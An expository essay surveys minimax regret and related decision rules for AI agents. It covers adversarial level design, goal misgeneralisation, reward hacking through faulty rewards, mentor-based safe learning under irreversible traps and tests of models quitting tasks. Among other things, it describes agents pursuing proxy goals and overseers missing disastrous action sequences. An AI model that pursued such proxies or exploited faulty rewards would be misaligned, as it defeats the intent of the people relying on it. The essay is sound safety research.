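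But if the old practice yields between 4 and 7 and the innovation between 5 and 10, maximin uses the innovation for every case, while minimax regret uses it for only 75%. If the old practice could yield as much as 20, minimax regret reduces the innovation's share to 6/21, or 29%, while maximin still uses the innovation for every case. Comparing an agent with an oracle therefore pushes it towards whichever option might turn out to be much better than the other, which is sometimes the old practice.

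Minimax regret can also make an agent bold in ways many people would dislike. On the farm, it leads the agent to plant rice, the only crop that can leave the barn empty. Or suppose an innovation may be 6 better or 60 worse than the old practice. Minimax regret has the agent use the innovation in 6/66, or about 9%, of cases. This lowers the largest average regret only from 6 to about 5.5, while exposing one case in eleven to a loss of 60. If the agent had to treat all cases alike, it would keep the old practice.

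D'Adamo calls minimax regret "opportunistic" rather than optimistic or pessimistic. The difference appears when one simple rule, such as an income limit for a training programme, has to cover many people. Suppose training would change one worker's income by between 1 and 4 units, a second worker's by between −1 and 4, and a third's by between −3 and 3. Minimax regret would choose the income limit by counting these workers as gains of 4, 3 and 0. It concentrates on people whom training is sure to help or sure to harm, and ignores those whose possible gain and loss are equal. Maximising the worst-case gain over "train nobody" would count the same three workers as 1, −1 and −3.

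Guarding against the worst case can mean doing more. Jin and colleagues studied Head Start, an American programme for young children from poor families. A standard method, which ignored unrecorded differences between the families who enrolled and those who didn't, produced a policy of enrolling no children. Their method allowed for those differences and produced a policy of enrolling children whose families had low incomes and whose mothers had little education. This can happen when the worst case without the programme is worse than the worst case with it. Anyone who asks for a cautious agent therefore needs to define "cautious" first, because avoiding terrible results and staying close to current practice can require opposite actions.

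### What a supplier of evidence can do

A seed merchant could change which crop minimax regret selects by adding beans to the options. Someone who supplies evidence can also influence an agent by leaving some of it out.

*Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2026) models a researcher who knows the true data and decides how much of them to disclose, but can't lie. The decision-maker applies maximin over every possibility consistent with what the researcher disclosed.

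One of Rosenthal's examples has 100 patients. Half are in group A, where nobody recovers with or without treatment. In group B, 5 of the 10 untreated patients recovered, as did 10 of the 40 treated patients. At these rates, 25% of all patients would recover if nobody were treated, and 12.5% would if everyone were. A decision-maker who sees all of this rejects the treatment.

Now suppose the researcher discloses who got the treatment and who recovered, but not which group each patient belonged to. The decision-maker knows only that 5 of the 100 patients recovered without treatment and 10 recovered with it. In the worst case for each option, nobody else would have recovered, so the recovery rate would be 5% without treatment and 10% with it. A decision-maker using maximin therefore chooses treatment, which is the inferior option.

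Even hiding only whether the 10 untreated patients in group B recovered is enough. The recovery rate with treatment is then known to be 12.5%, while the rate without it could be zero.

Rosenthal proves that a researcher can steer a maximin decision-maker to any option, whatever the truth, if and only if all the options have the same worst case before any disclosure. This is true of standard treatment choices, since any treatment might turn out to help nobody. The worst cases may differ if the treatments have different known costs. Knowing what the researcher wants doesn't protect the decision-maker, because the researcher can choose a disclosure from which the decision-maker can infer nothing further. Rosenthal cites a review suggesting that this kind of suppression happens in practice. Over 30% of the observational studies it sampled from a leading political science journal reached statistical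 significance only after the researchers added control variables, without disclosing or justifying the effect on the results.

Minimax regret partly protects against a researcher who withholds information. If the decision-maker has to choose one treatment for everyone, a researcher who discloses nothing can make all the treatments tie, so any of them is an acceptable choice. If the decision-maker can divide the patients, Rosenthal proves that some treatments are so bad that no disclosure could lead to everyone getting them. But the researcher still has some influence. In the example with 100 patients, if the researcher hides the groups, the recovery rate could be anywhere from 5% to 55% without treatment and from 10% to 60% with it. The treatment could be up to 55 points better or 45 points worse, so under Manski's rule 55% of patients get it, whereas nobody would get it with full disclosure.

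A baseline gives a different kind of protection. If the researcher can't lie, the truth is always among the possibilities the decision-maker considers. So a decision-maker who leaves the baseline only for something at least as good in every one of those possibilities can't do worse on average than the baseline. In the example, if current practice is not to treat, hiding the groups achieves nothing, since 10% is less than 55%.

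The supplier can still prevent improvements. Suppose current practice is to treat everyone. A decision-maker with the full data would stop, because stopping would double the recovery rate. If the supplier hides the groups, stopping might be up to 55 points worse, so the treatment stays in use. A developer who uses current practice as the baseline should be especially careful about evidence from people who benefit from that practice, and should ask them to commit, before they see the data, to what they will disclose.

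## Training agents to keep regret low

A developer can train an agent towards low regret by choosing which environments it practises in. This is useful when a simulator can produce endless environments but nobody knows which kinds the agent will meet in use. Researchers call each version of the environment a level, which plays the same role here as a state.

A developer can draw levels at random or train a second AI system, the adversary, to design them. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) matches these methods to the old decision rules. Random levels correspond to assuming equal odds. An adversary that minimises the agent's reward corresponds to maximin, and one that maximises the agent's regret corresponds to minimax regret.

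### Why the adversary needs a comparator

Suppose an agent is learning to find the goal in a maze, and the adversary can build any of three:

| Maze | Agent's average reward | Best possible reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Long winding path | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that designs training mazes to minimise the agent's reward will wall in the goal, and the agent will learn nothing. If the adversary maximises regret instead, it gains nothing by building an impossible maze, because the comparator fails there too. It builds mazes with winding paths to the goal, which are hard but solvable.

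Dennis and colleagues also show that maximin can choose a policy that never succeeds. One policy earns 0 on both of two levels, and another earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin picks the policy that always earns 0, because the other's worst score is −1. Minimax regret picks the other, because its largest regret is 1, while the policy that always earns 0 has a largest regret of 100.

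Giving every level equal odds can also favour a policy that fails on some of them. Suppose one policy earns 75 on each of five levels, while five specialists each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the other. The specialists average 80, so equal odds favour them. Minimax regret picks the policy that never fails. In general, if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret provably chooses such a policy, as long as the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than both the range of rewards among successes and the range among failures.

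### PAIRED and its second agent

Outside toy problems, nobody knows the best possible reward on each level. Dennis and colleagues therefore used another learning agent as the comparator. Their method, PAIRED, trains an adversary, a protagonist (the agent the developer wants) and an antagonist (the comparator). Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze by placing a starting point, a goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid of 169 squares.
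2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best result minus the protagonist's average. If the antagonist's best is 0.8 and the protagonist scores 0, 0 and 0.6, the estimate is 0.6.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it. (In some experiments, the protagonist and antagonist learned from the ordinary maze reward instead.)

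The mazes get harder as the protagonist improves. An agent gets a higher reward for reaching the goal in fewer steps. With a limit of 250 steps, it gets 0.91 for taking 25 steps and 0.28 for taking 200. The adversary therefore gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary has to build a harder one.

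Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes. In one, called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a reward-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. The test covered only five training runs per method, with ten trials each.

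PAIRED's theoretical results apply at an equilibrium, where no learner can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the adversary and antagonist also coordinate their response to the protagonist, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy. Without that coordination, the proof guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level.

That guarantee means little if the antagonist is weak. If neither agent can open a locked door, every maze that requires it has an estimated regret of zero, and the adversary gets no reward for building one. Estimated regret may then fall to zero while the protagonist still can't open locked doors. Dennis and colleagues worried that an antagonist might stop learning early, so for each maze they tried using the best-performing agent in a group as the antagonist. This worked less well than a fixed antagonist, possibly because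 the adversary could no longer coordinate with a single antagonist.

The adversary can also fail to start learning. One version placed blocks differently and, according to Dennis and colleagues, probably began with mostly impossible mazes. Both agents would then fail, leaving no difference between them for the adversary to learn from. Protagonists trained with this version learned to solve paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual version.

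### When the comparator can see the answer

A very strong comparator causes a different problem. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and missing it earns -1. The comparator is the best policy for each maze, so it always reaches the goal and earns 1. The agent can only guess, which earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 and training can't reduce it.

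Now suppose the adversary can also build ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. Regret there is at most 0.9, even for an agent that fails every time. The adversary therefore chooses only T-mazes, and the agent never practises on the mazes where it could improve. Its largest regret is 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze or none, so the two outcomes are equally good under minimax regret.

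The regret in the T-mazes is unavoidable. If the comparator also had to guess, it would earn 0 there, and the adversary would switch to the ordinary mazes. But finding the best equally informed policy for every collection of levels is usually impractical, and it requires a prior.

Beukman and colleagues keep the all-knowing comparator and train in rounds. They first find a minimax regret policy. They then fix what the agent does in any situation that could arise on the levels the adversary chose, remove those levels, and minimise the largest regret on the rest. They repeat this until no levels remain. The agent keeps its original worst-case guarantee, and no round can increase the largest regret on the remaining levels.

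They tested an approximate version, ReMiDi, on a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The adversary can show the agent the answer or hide it, and hiding it multiplies the rewards and penalties by ten. Even the best guesser then has a regret of about 19.7, while an agent that can see the answer can't have a regret above 2. A standard regret-based method trained its agent almost entirely on hidden answers, and the agent chose more or less at random even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent guessed equally well when the answer was hidden and was always right when it could see the answer.

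The same thing happened with simulated walking robots. The adversary could either disturb the robot's movements or set a task that depended on guessing a hidden action. The scores below come from ordinary walking after training:

| Robot | Standard regret-based training | Reward-minimising adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
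| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause the problem, which they say was rarely serious in earlier benchmarks. This is partly because a single policy could often do well on every level, and partly because practical methods estimate regret badly, which can stop the adversary from settling on the T-mazes. Better estimates could therefore make the problem worse. ReMiDi needs to know which observations are possible on which levels, and its guarantees hold only at equilibrium, which training may never reach.

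### What practical estimates track

Many later methods generate random levels instead of training an antagonist. They score each level by its estimated regret and keep the highest-scoring ones for practice. One common score is the agent's best past result on a level minus its current predicted result, which makes the agent's own past performance the comparator. Another is the average amount by which the agent's results exceed its predictions.

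In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked both scores on a simulated robot that navigates with a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 levels on which the robot's success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. True regret should be low on levels the robot has mastered. But the first score rose slightly with the success rate, and the second was so noisy that mastered levels often ranked alongside useful ones. The robot was therefore spending much of its training on levels it could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot predicts its own results poorly because it sees only part of its surroundings.

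True regret worked well in the same environment. When the researchers allowed only solvable levels and scored each by the robot's failure rate, the trained robots were among the best. The same score performed poorly when they also allowed impossible levels, because levels with a walled-in goal have a failure rate of 100% even though their regret is zero. The problem therefore seems to be the estimates of regret rather than regret itself.

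Their alternative scores a level by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. This is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. Agents trained on the highest-scoring levels beat those trained by existing regret-based methods in four environments. In one, most methods did about equally well on mazes designed by people, and the advantage appeared only on the levels where each method did worst.

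This score, called learnability, has no comparator and lacks the worst-case guarantee of minimax regret. It applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. It doesn't solve the problem of the T-mazes either. An agent that turns left or right at random succeeds half the time, so both T-mazes get the highest possible score even though there is nothing more to learn.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) return to regret in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* and propose a better estimate of it. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.3 at the start of a maze. It finds a key, its expectation rises to 0.8, and then it gets lost and fails. If the prediction of 0.8 was right, a better policy could have achieved at least that much, so the agent's regret is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The older scores would tend to miss this maze, because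 one requires a high past result and the other requires the agent to do better than it expected. To exclude impossible levels, the paper sets the new estimate to zero for any level the agent has never solved, but this also excludes levels that are only too hard for now.

In mazes where the agent had to fetch a key to unlock a door, this estimate greatly improved an existing regret-based method, while training on learnability worked poorly. Mead and colleagues got even better results by having the adversary build each maze as the agent explored it, which showed the adversary more precisely which of its choices had caused the agent trouble. The method's advantage grew with the size of the maze, but training took about four times as long, and all the tests used small grid worlds.

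### Cheese that is usually in the corner

An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. It may learn to find the cheese or to run to the corner, and either way it would earn almost the same reward in training. Researchers call the second outcome goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one.

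Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that training on average reward can leave an agent pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, rewards run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop with this mouse. If the cheese is always somewhere else after training, the mouse will keep missing it.

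Minimax regret rules this out in theory. The adversary can put the cheese away from the corner in every maze, so a mouse that ignores the cheese has a large regret, however rare such mazes were at first. By the theorem, if an agent's worst expected regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average reward in use is also within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of levels it meets. The basic proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level, so that zero regret is possible everywhere. If something is hidden, as in the T-mazes, the guarantee weakens by the amount of unavoidable regret.

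Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the mouse may learn to look for the dish instead of the cheese. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels but plentiful in the tests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting more than it needs. The researchers varied how many training levels could reveal the wrong goal, from one in 100,000 to one in 10.

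With random levels, the agents pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in the first and third worlds, or 1% in the second. In the first world, every regret-based method still trained mice to go to the cheese when the share was 1%, and some did at lower shares. The best results came from an adversary that could edit existing levels and used a program to calculate the highest possible reward on each. This combination was highly robust in all three worlds, at every share above zero.

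That program was a real oracle, which developers won't usually have. In the world of keys and chests, the same adversary did worse than random levels when the comparator was the agent's best-ever result instead. Chests were rare in the levels the agent most needed, so it seldom got a high score there by chance. Its best-ever result was therefore a weak comparator, which again made the levels look less important than they were.

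Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two further limits of the method. Developers must be able to produce the revealing levels before they deploy the agent, and the reward on those levels must be right. The second condition worries me less in a maze than in open-ended work, where rewards are most likely to be wrong in unusual cases.

An adversary that searches for high regret would find levels with a faulty reward as readily as levels where the agent makes mistakes, and would then train the agent on the faulty reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests using minimax regret when nobody knows how closely the measured reward tracks the true one, but leaves this to future work.

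### Language models and self-driving cars

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, applied the idea to language models. Their system, eva, samples several answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model, a second model trained to predict human preferences. It estimates regret as the best answer's score minus the average or worst score. It then writes variations on the prompts with the highest regret and trains the language model on them.

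The comparator is therefore the model's own better answers to the same prompt. If all its answers are equally bad, the estimated regret is zero, even if another model could have answered well.

Used with one training method, eva raised the win rate of Gemma-2-9B, a small and now old model, from 51.6% to 60.1% on a set of difficult prompts. The win rate was 57.5% when the prompts to vary were chosen without using regret, so about 6 of the 8.5 points came from new prompts and less than 3 from using regret to choose which prompts to vary. Favouring prompts with low regret gave only 52.3%. Ye and colleagues warn that an inaccurate reward model could reinforce biases or false statements.

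Some newer methods choose training tasks without measuring regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, because computing exact regret would require knowing the best policy for each level. *Actor-Curator* (2026) trains a second model to pick the problems that should improve a language model most. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), treats regret and learnability as serving the same purpose. They do if the purpose is to find useful practice, but only minimax regret limits how far the agent can fall short of the best policy on levels it rarely sees.

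Training can also measure regret against a baseline policy. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) train a driving system against simulated cars that try to make it fail. They compare the system with a frozen copy of the original facing the same attack, and give extra weight to the scenes where it falls furthest behind the copy.

Suppose the original system and the new one both score −10 in a crash that neither could avoid, while in another scene the original scores 8 and the new one 2. Training on the lowest scores would focus on the crash, whereas training on the largest regrets focuses on the second scene, where the original's score shows that a better result is possible. Nie and colleagues say that ordinary adversarial training can make a driving system too cautious in normal traffic. They also limit how far the new system may depart from the original. As with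 any baseline, the new system has zero regret when it repeats the original's mistakes.

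## Choosing a comparator when mistakes cannot be undone

A simulated car can crash thousands of times while its driving system learns, because the simulator restarts after each crash. Outside a simulator, an agent may fall into a trap, a state from which no later action can recover the lost value.

Suppose an agent faces two unlabelled buttons. One gives a reward of 1 a day forever, and the other permanently ends all reward. The agent can't find out which is which without pressing one, and waiting gives no reward. Over *T* days, an oracle presses the good button at once and collects *T*. An agent that always picks the left button has a regret of *T* if that button is the bad one, and an agent that never presses either has a regret of *T* either way. The agent's best strategy is to choose a button by coin toss on the first day, which gives an average regret of *T*/2.

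The regret is 5 over ten days and 500 over a thousand. If the wrong button only wasted a day, the agent could try one, see what happened and switch, and its regret would never exceed 1. With the trap, even the best agent loses half of what the oracle earns, however long it runs. All of that regret is unavoidable, so it can't show whether the agent is a good learner.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than the horizon in both. Some further assumption is necessary, usually that traps don't exist.

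### How most guarantees avoid the problem

Most learning algorithms with proven regret bounds work by trying everything and seeing what works best. This is safe only if later success can make up for any mistake. Some proofs assume that the environment has no traps. Others assume that time is divided into episodes and that the agent returns to its starting point after each one.

A third approach makes the assumption implicitly, through its choice of comparator. Suppose the farm's agent irrigates with salty water in its first year. It harvests 5 units, but the salt ruins the soil, and it harvests nothing for the next 19 years. The farmers, working the same land without the salt, would have harvested 5 units every year, or 100 in total, so the agent's regret against them is 95. Now suppose the comparator instead takes over the agent's field at the start of each year. It also harvests 5 units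 in the first year and nothing afterwards, because the soil is ruined, so the agent's regret is zero.

Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such guarantees can enter every trap they come across, because they keep exploring at random. That may be acceptable in a video game, but not in surgery. Where mistakes are permanent, the comparator should start in the same state as the agent, and its own actions should determine which states it reaches afterward.

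The agent still needs a way to learn what is dangerous without trying it. One option is to let it ask a mentor, a trusted person or policy that can show it what to do, and also to use that mentor as the comparator.

### A mentor who can be asked

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. In each round the agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks the mentor, who then chooses the action. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through every round, so the regret is

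*R* = (*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₜ) − (*a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₜ),

where *m* and *a* are the mentor's and the agent's payoffs in each of the *t* rounds.

Small differences in safety compound quickly under this measure. A mentor who is 99.99% safe in each round has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, while an agent that is 99.9% safe has a 37% chance. The regret is 0.54, even though the average gap per round is less than one in a thousand. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, whereas ordinary guarantees only require the average regret per round to do so.

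The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, which it can apply to similar cases. Reusing the mentor's action for one input on another input reduces safety by at most *L* times the distance between the two inputs, compared with what the mentor would have done there, where *L* is a fixed constant.

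The first result is that being able to ask the mentor for help may not prevent a catastrophe. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then in some cases the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a slight risk of catastrophe, and the agent can't use an answer about one section to learn about the others. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. The risk from the wrong action is 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section and falls steadily to zero at the edges, so it averages 1 in 40,000. The agent must guess in at least nine-tenths of the sections, and half its guesses are wrong. It therefore takes that risk about 450,000 times and has roughly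 a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

### When the agent can stop asking

The agent does much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues use two standard measures of simplicity. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the inputs can force on the best possible learner. If it is finite, the improvement holds for any inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of inputs for which the set contains a policy matching every possible way to assign one of two actions to each input. If only the VC dimension is finite, the improvement also requires that no small region of inputs be too likely.

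Suppose a mentor operates on every tumour above a cut-off size that the agent doesn't know. The VC dimension is 1, because no such rule operates on a smaller tumour and leaves a larger one. The Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent could keep choosing sizes ever closer to the cut-off. In the example with 10,000 sections, the mentor could follow any pattern across the sections, so the VC dimension is 10,000, and it grows without limit as the proof adds sections.

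Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. In most rounds it draws a policy according to the weights and follows it. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, to keep learning, and whenever it hasn't seen the mentor choose the proposed action on a similar enough input.

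The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the harm from each. The weights limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor. The check for similar inputs limits the harm each time, because the agent's wrong action is always one that the mentor chose in a nearly identical case. If each input is a single number, and we ignore constants and logarithms, a million rounds give about 100 mistakes that each add a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 1%. The agent asks the mentor for help in about 100,000 of those rounds, or one in ten.

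The agent has to know roughly how long it will work, since it sets its threshold for similarity accordingly. One that expects a million rounds is more careful from the start than one that expects a thousand. (A standard technique, restarting with a doubled horizon, can remove this requirement.)

### Earning rewards as well as avoiding disaster

Most jobs require more than avoiding irreversible mistakes. The 2024 paper ends with the question of whether an agent could also earn high rewards in a world with traps and no restarts, while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, under similar assumptions.

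Their comparator is the mentor starting from the same place as the agent and working separately. To split the regret in two, they ask what the mentor would have earned at each step in the situations the agent reached. In the farm example, the mentor is the farmers who never salted their soil. These farmers earn 100 on their own land and would have earned 5 on the agent's ruined land, the same as the agent did. The whole regret of 95 therefore comes from reaching worse situations, and none from acting badly in them.

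The proof needs no new algorithm. The agent never sees the payoffs in the earlier problem, so the guarantee for that problem holds for every set of payoffs that fits the assumptions. One such set tracks the chance of ending up in situations as good as the mentor's. If the agent's total regret under these payoffs approaches zero, its shortfall in reward grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

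The guarantee is weak for complicated inputs. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bounds on both regret and questions grow like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Over a million rounds, that is about 32,000 when *n* is 1 and about 530,000 when *n* is 10, ignoring constants. In the second case, the agent could ask for help in more than half of the rounds, so it would not be very independent. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of examples before it starts, so that it needn't learn everything by asking.

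### Doing better than the mentor

Kosoy sets a higher standard than matching the mentor by using the best policy for the true environment as the comparator, like the climate oracle on the farm. To make this standard achievable despite traps, Kosoy assumes more about the human, here called an adviser. The adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every situation. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, which describes an earlier version, weakened a previous requirement that the best action be the adviser's most likely choice.

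The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the adviser. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because the adviser never enters traps. Otherwise the agent lets the adviser decide and learns from the result. It drops hypotheses that become too unlikely.

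Suppose there are three buttons, and someone must press one every day. One is fatal, one gives a reward of 1, and one gives a reward of 10. If the mentor always presses the button that gives 1, the agents of Plaut and colleagues learn to do the same, and they have no regret. Kosoy's guarantee doesn't apply to that mentor. But if an adviser pressed the button that gives 10 one day in twenty and the button that gives 1 on the other days, the adviser would average only 1.45 a day, while Kosoy's agent would approach 10.

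For a horizon of a million steps, Kosoy's bound gives a total regret of around 32,000 and about 32 requests for help, ignoring constant factors. But one of those factors in the regret bound is the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, this multiplies the bound by 1,000, so it guarantees nothing until the horizon reaches about a trillion steps.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a mentor with maximin. The agent lists possible models of the world from most to least likely, stops once their combined probability passes a chosen level, and picks the policy whose worst case across the listed models is best. Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and a plan is disastrous only under the last. At a level of 95%, the agent considers the first three models and may adopt the plan, but at 99% it considers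 all four and is much more likely to reject it.

Such an agent would rarely explore, so it sometimes lets the mentor act. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and defers if, under those models, the mentor seems likely to beat the agent's own worst case by at least a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops deferring. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an unprecedented kind of event before the mentor does, even if its designers never thought of that event.

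The first of these results compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current state, so on its own it would not count the salted field against the agent. The second result protects against traps. But computing this agent's beliefs exactly is intractable in general, and Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal to approximate.

| Work | What the human must do | What the agent must start with | Comparator |
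|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Follow a fixed policy | A set of policies that includes the mentor's, and a way to judge similarity | The mentor, facing the same inputs |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Follow a fixed policy | The same | The mentor, working separately from the same start |
| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | The best policy for the true environment |
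| Cohen and Hutter | Follow a policy the agent considers possible | A prior that gives the truth some weight | The mentor, taking over from the agent's current position |

The last two approaches need a prior, which is awkward under deep uncertainty. The first two replace it with a measure of similarity. Such a measure seems easier to defend in a field like medicine, where doctors already reason from similar cases, but it can fail. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped above 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the two spots as similar.

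### Mentors who are wrong or out of their depth

Low regret against a mentor means little if the mentor is dangerous. A mentor who is 99.9% safe in each round has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 rounds. An agent that was certain to cause a catastrophe would therefore have a regret of just 0.00005. An auditor should report the mentor's own chance of avoiding catastrophe next to the agent's regret. Plaut and colleagues accept this point, and reply that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they suggest it may be better not to use AI for the task.

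A mistake by Kosoy's adviser can do lasting damage. Suppose the adviser does something that causes disaster one time in a hundred, but no disaster follows this time. The agent concludes the action is safe and may repeat it hundreds of times. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a similar weakness, because its protection covers only events that haven't happened yet.

A careful mentor can also misjudge unfamiliar situations. Suppose the farm's agent replaces the pumps with a control system of its own design and then asks the farmers which setting is safe. The farmers ran the old pumps without trouble for years, but they don't know how to run the new system. Kosoy's theorem requires the adviser to be safe in every situation, including those that only the agent would have created, which is a much stronger requirement than a good record at the adviser's usual work. An agent that mostly copies its mentor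 is less exposed to this problem because it seldom creates situations the mentor wouldn't, but it also gives up most of the chance to improve on the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter raise a related worry about mentors who watch an agent and step in when they see danger. These mentors may fail to recognise a complicated and disastrous series of actions in progress, even if they would never carry one out themselves. In Cohen and Hutter's own design, the mentor only demonstrates actions, and the agent's pessimism is meant to prevent disasters.

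### A thousand wrong answers in a row

Low average regret is also compatible with a run of failures. *“Max out the regret during training” is extremely infeasible*, an exchange of comments under the online post *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, discusses a model with a proven limit on its total regret. One commenter objects that if the model's regret so far is 1,000 below the limit, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without breaking the guarantee. The other commenter agrees, but replies that the plan requires only a guarantee of good average performance. To be sure of one good answer, the developer could run the model 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of its training.

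This reply works if nothing irreversible depends on the first 1,000 answers. Suppose a developer uses the model to look for faults in another system before releasing that system, and the model misses a given fault one time in ten. If the misses were independent, three checks would find the fault 99.9% of the time. A regret bound doesn't guarantee independence, so the reply requires 1,001 runs instead of three. The developer can wait for all of them, but a surgeon can't repeat an operation on the same patient that many times.

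The 2024 paper's bound on total catastrophe largely answers this objection. If an agent's total regret is at most 1%, its allowance for failure can't grow over time, because the 1% covers the whole run.

The later bound on reward is weaker if taken alone. Suppose a mentor earns 1, the maximum, in each of a million rounds, and the agent's regret is at most 32,000. An agent that fell into a trap in the first half of the run would lose at least 500,000 in reward, so the chance of that is at most 6.4%. But the bound could hold even if the agent were certain to fall into a trap in the last 32,000 rounds, because at most 32,000 in reward would be left to lose. The algorithm's separate guarantee about catastrophe limits this risk, but a developer who used only the regret bound as a standard would overlook it. The horizon should therefore extend well beyond the agent's working period, so that regret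 includes the value of what the agent leaves behind.

### Whether agents know when to ask

Both results by Plaut and colleagues require the agent to judge perfectly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, which is hard in practice. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert whenever it seemed uncertain. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level.

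Two simple rules did best. One had the agent ask for help when its most likely action had a low probability, and the other had it ask with a fixed probability at every step. The second worked because an agent that misses the coin keeps wandering and so has more time to ask. Plaut notes that this depends on the wrong goal being harmless. If the wall had killed the agent, many requests would have come too late.

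Results with language models are more encouraging. In another test that Plaut describes, researchers gave 12 models 144 tasks involving tools such as web browsers, and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Telling the models only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The researchers didn't test a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not explain all of the gain.

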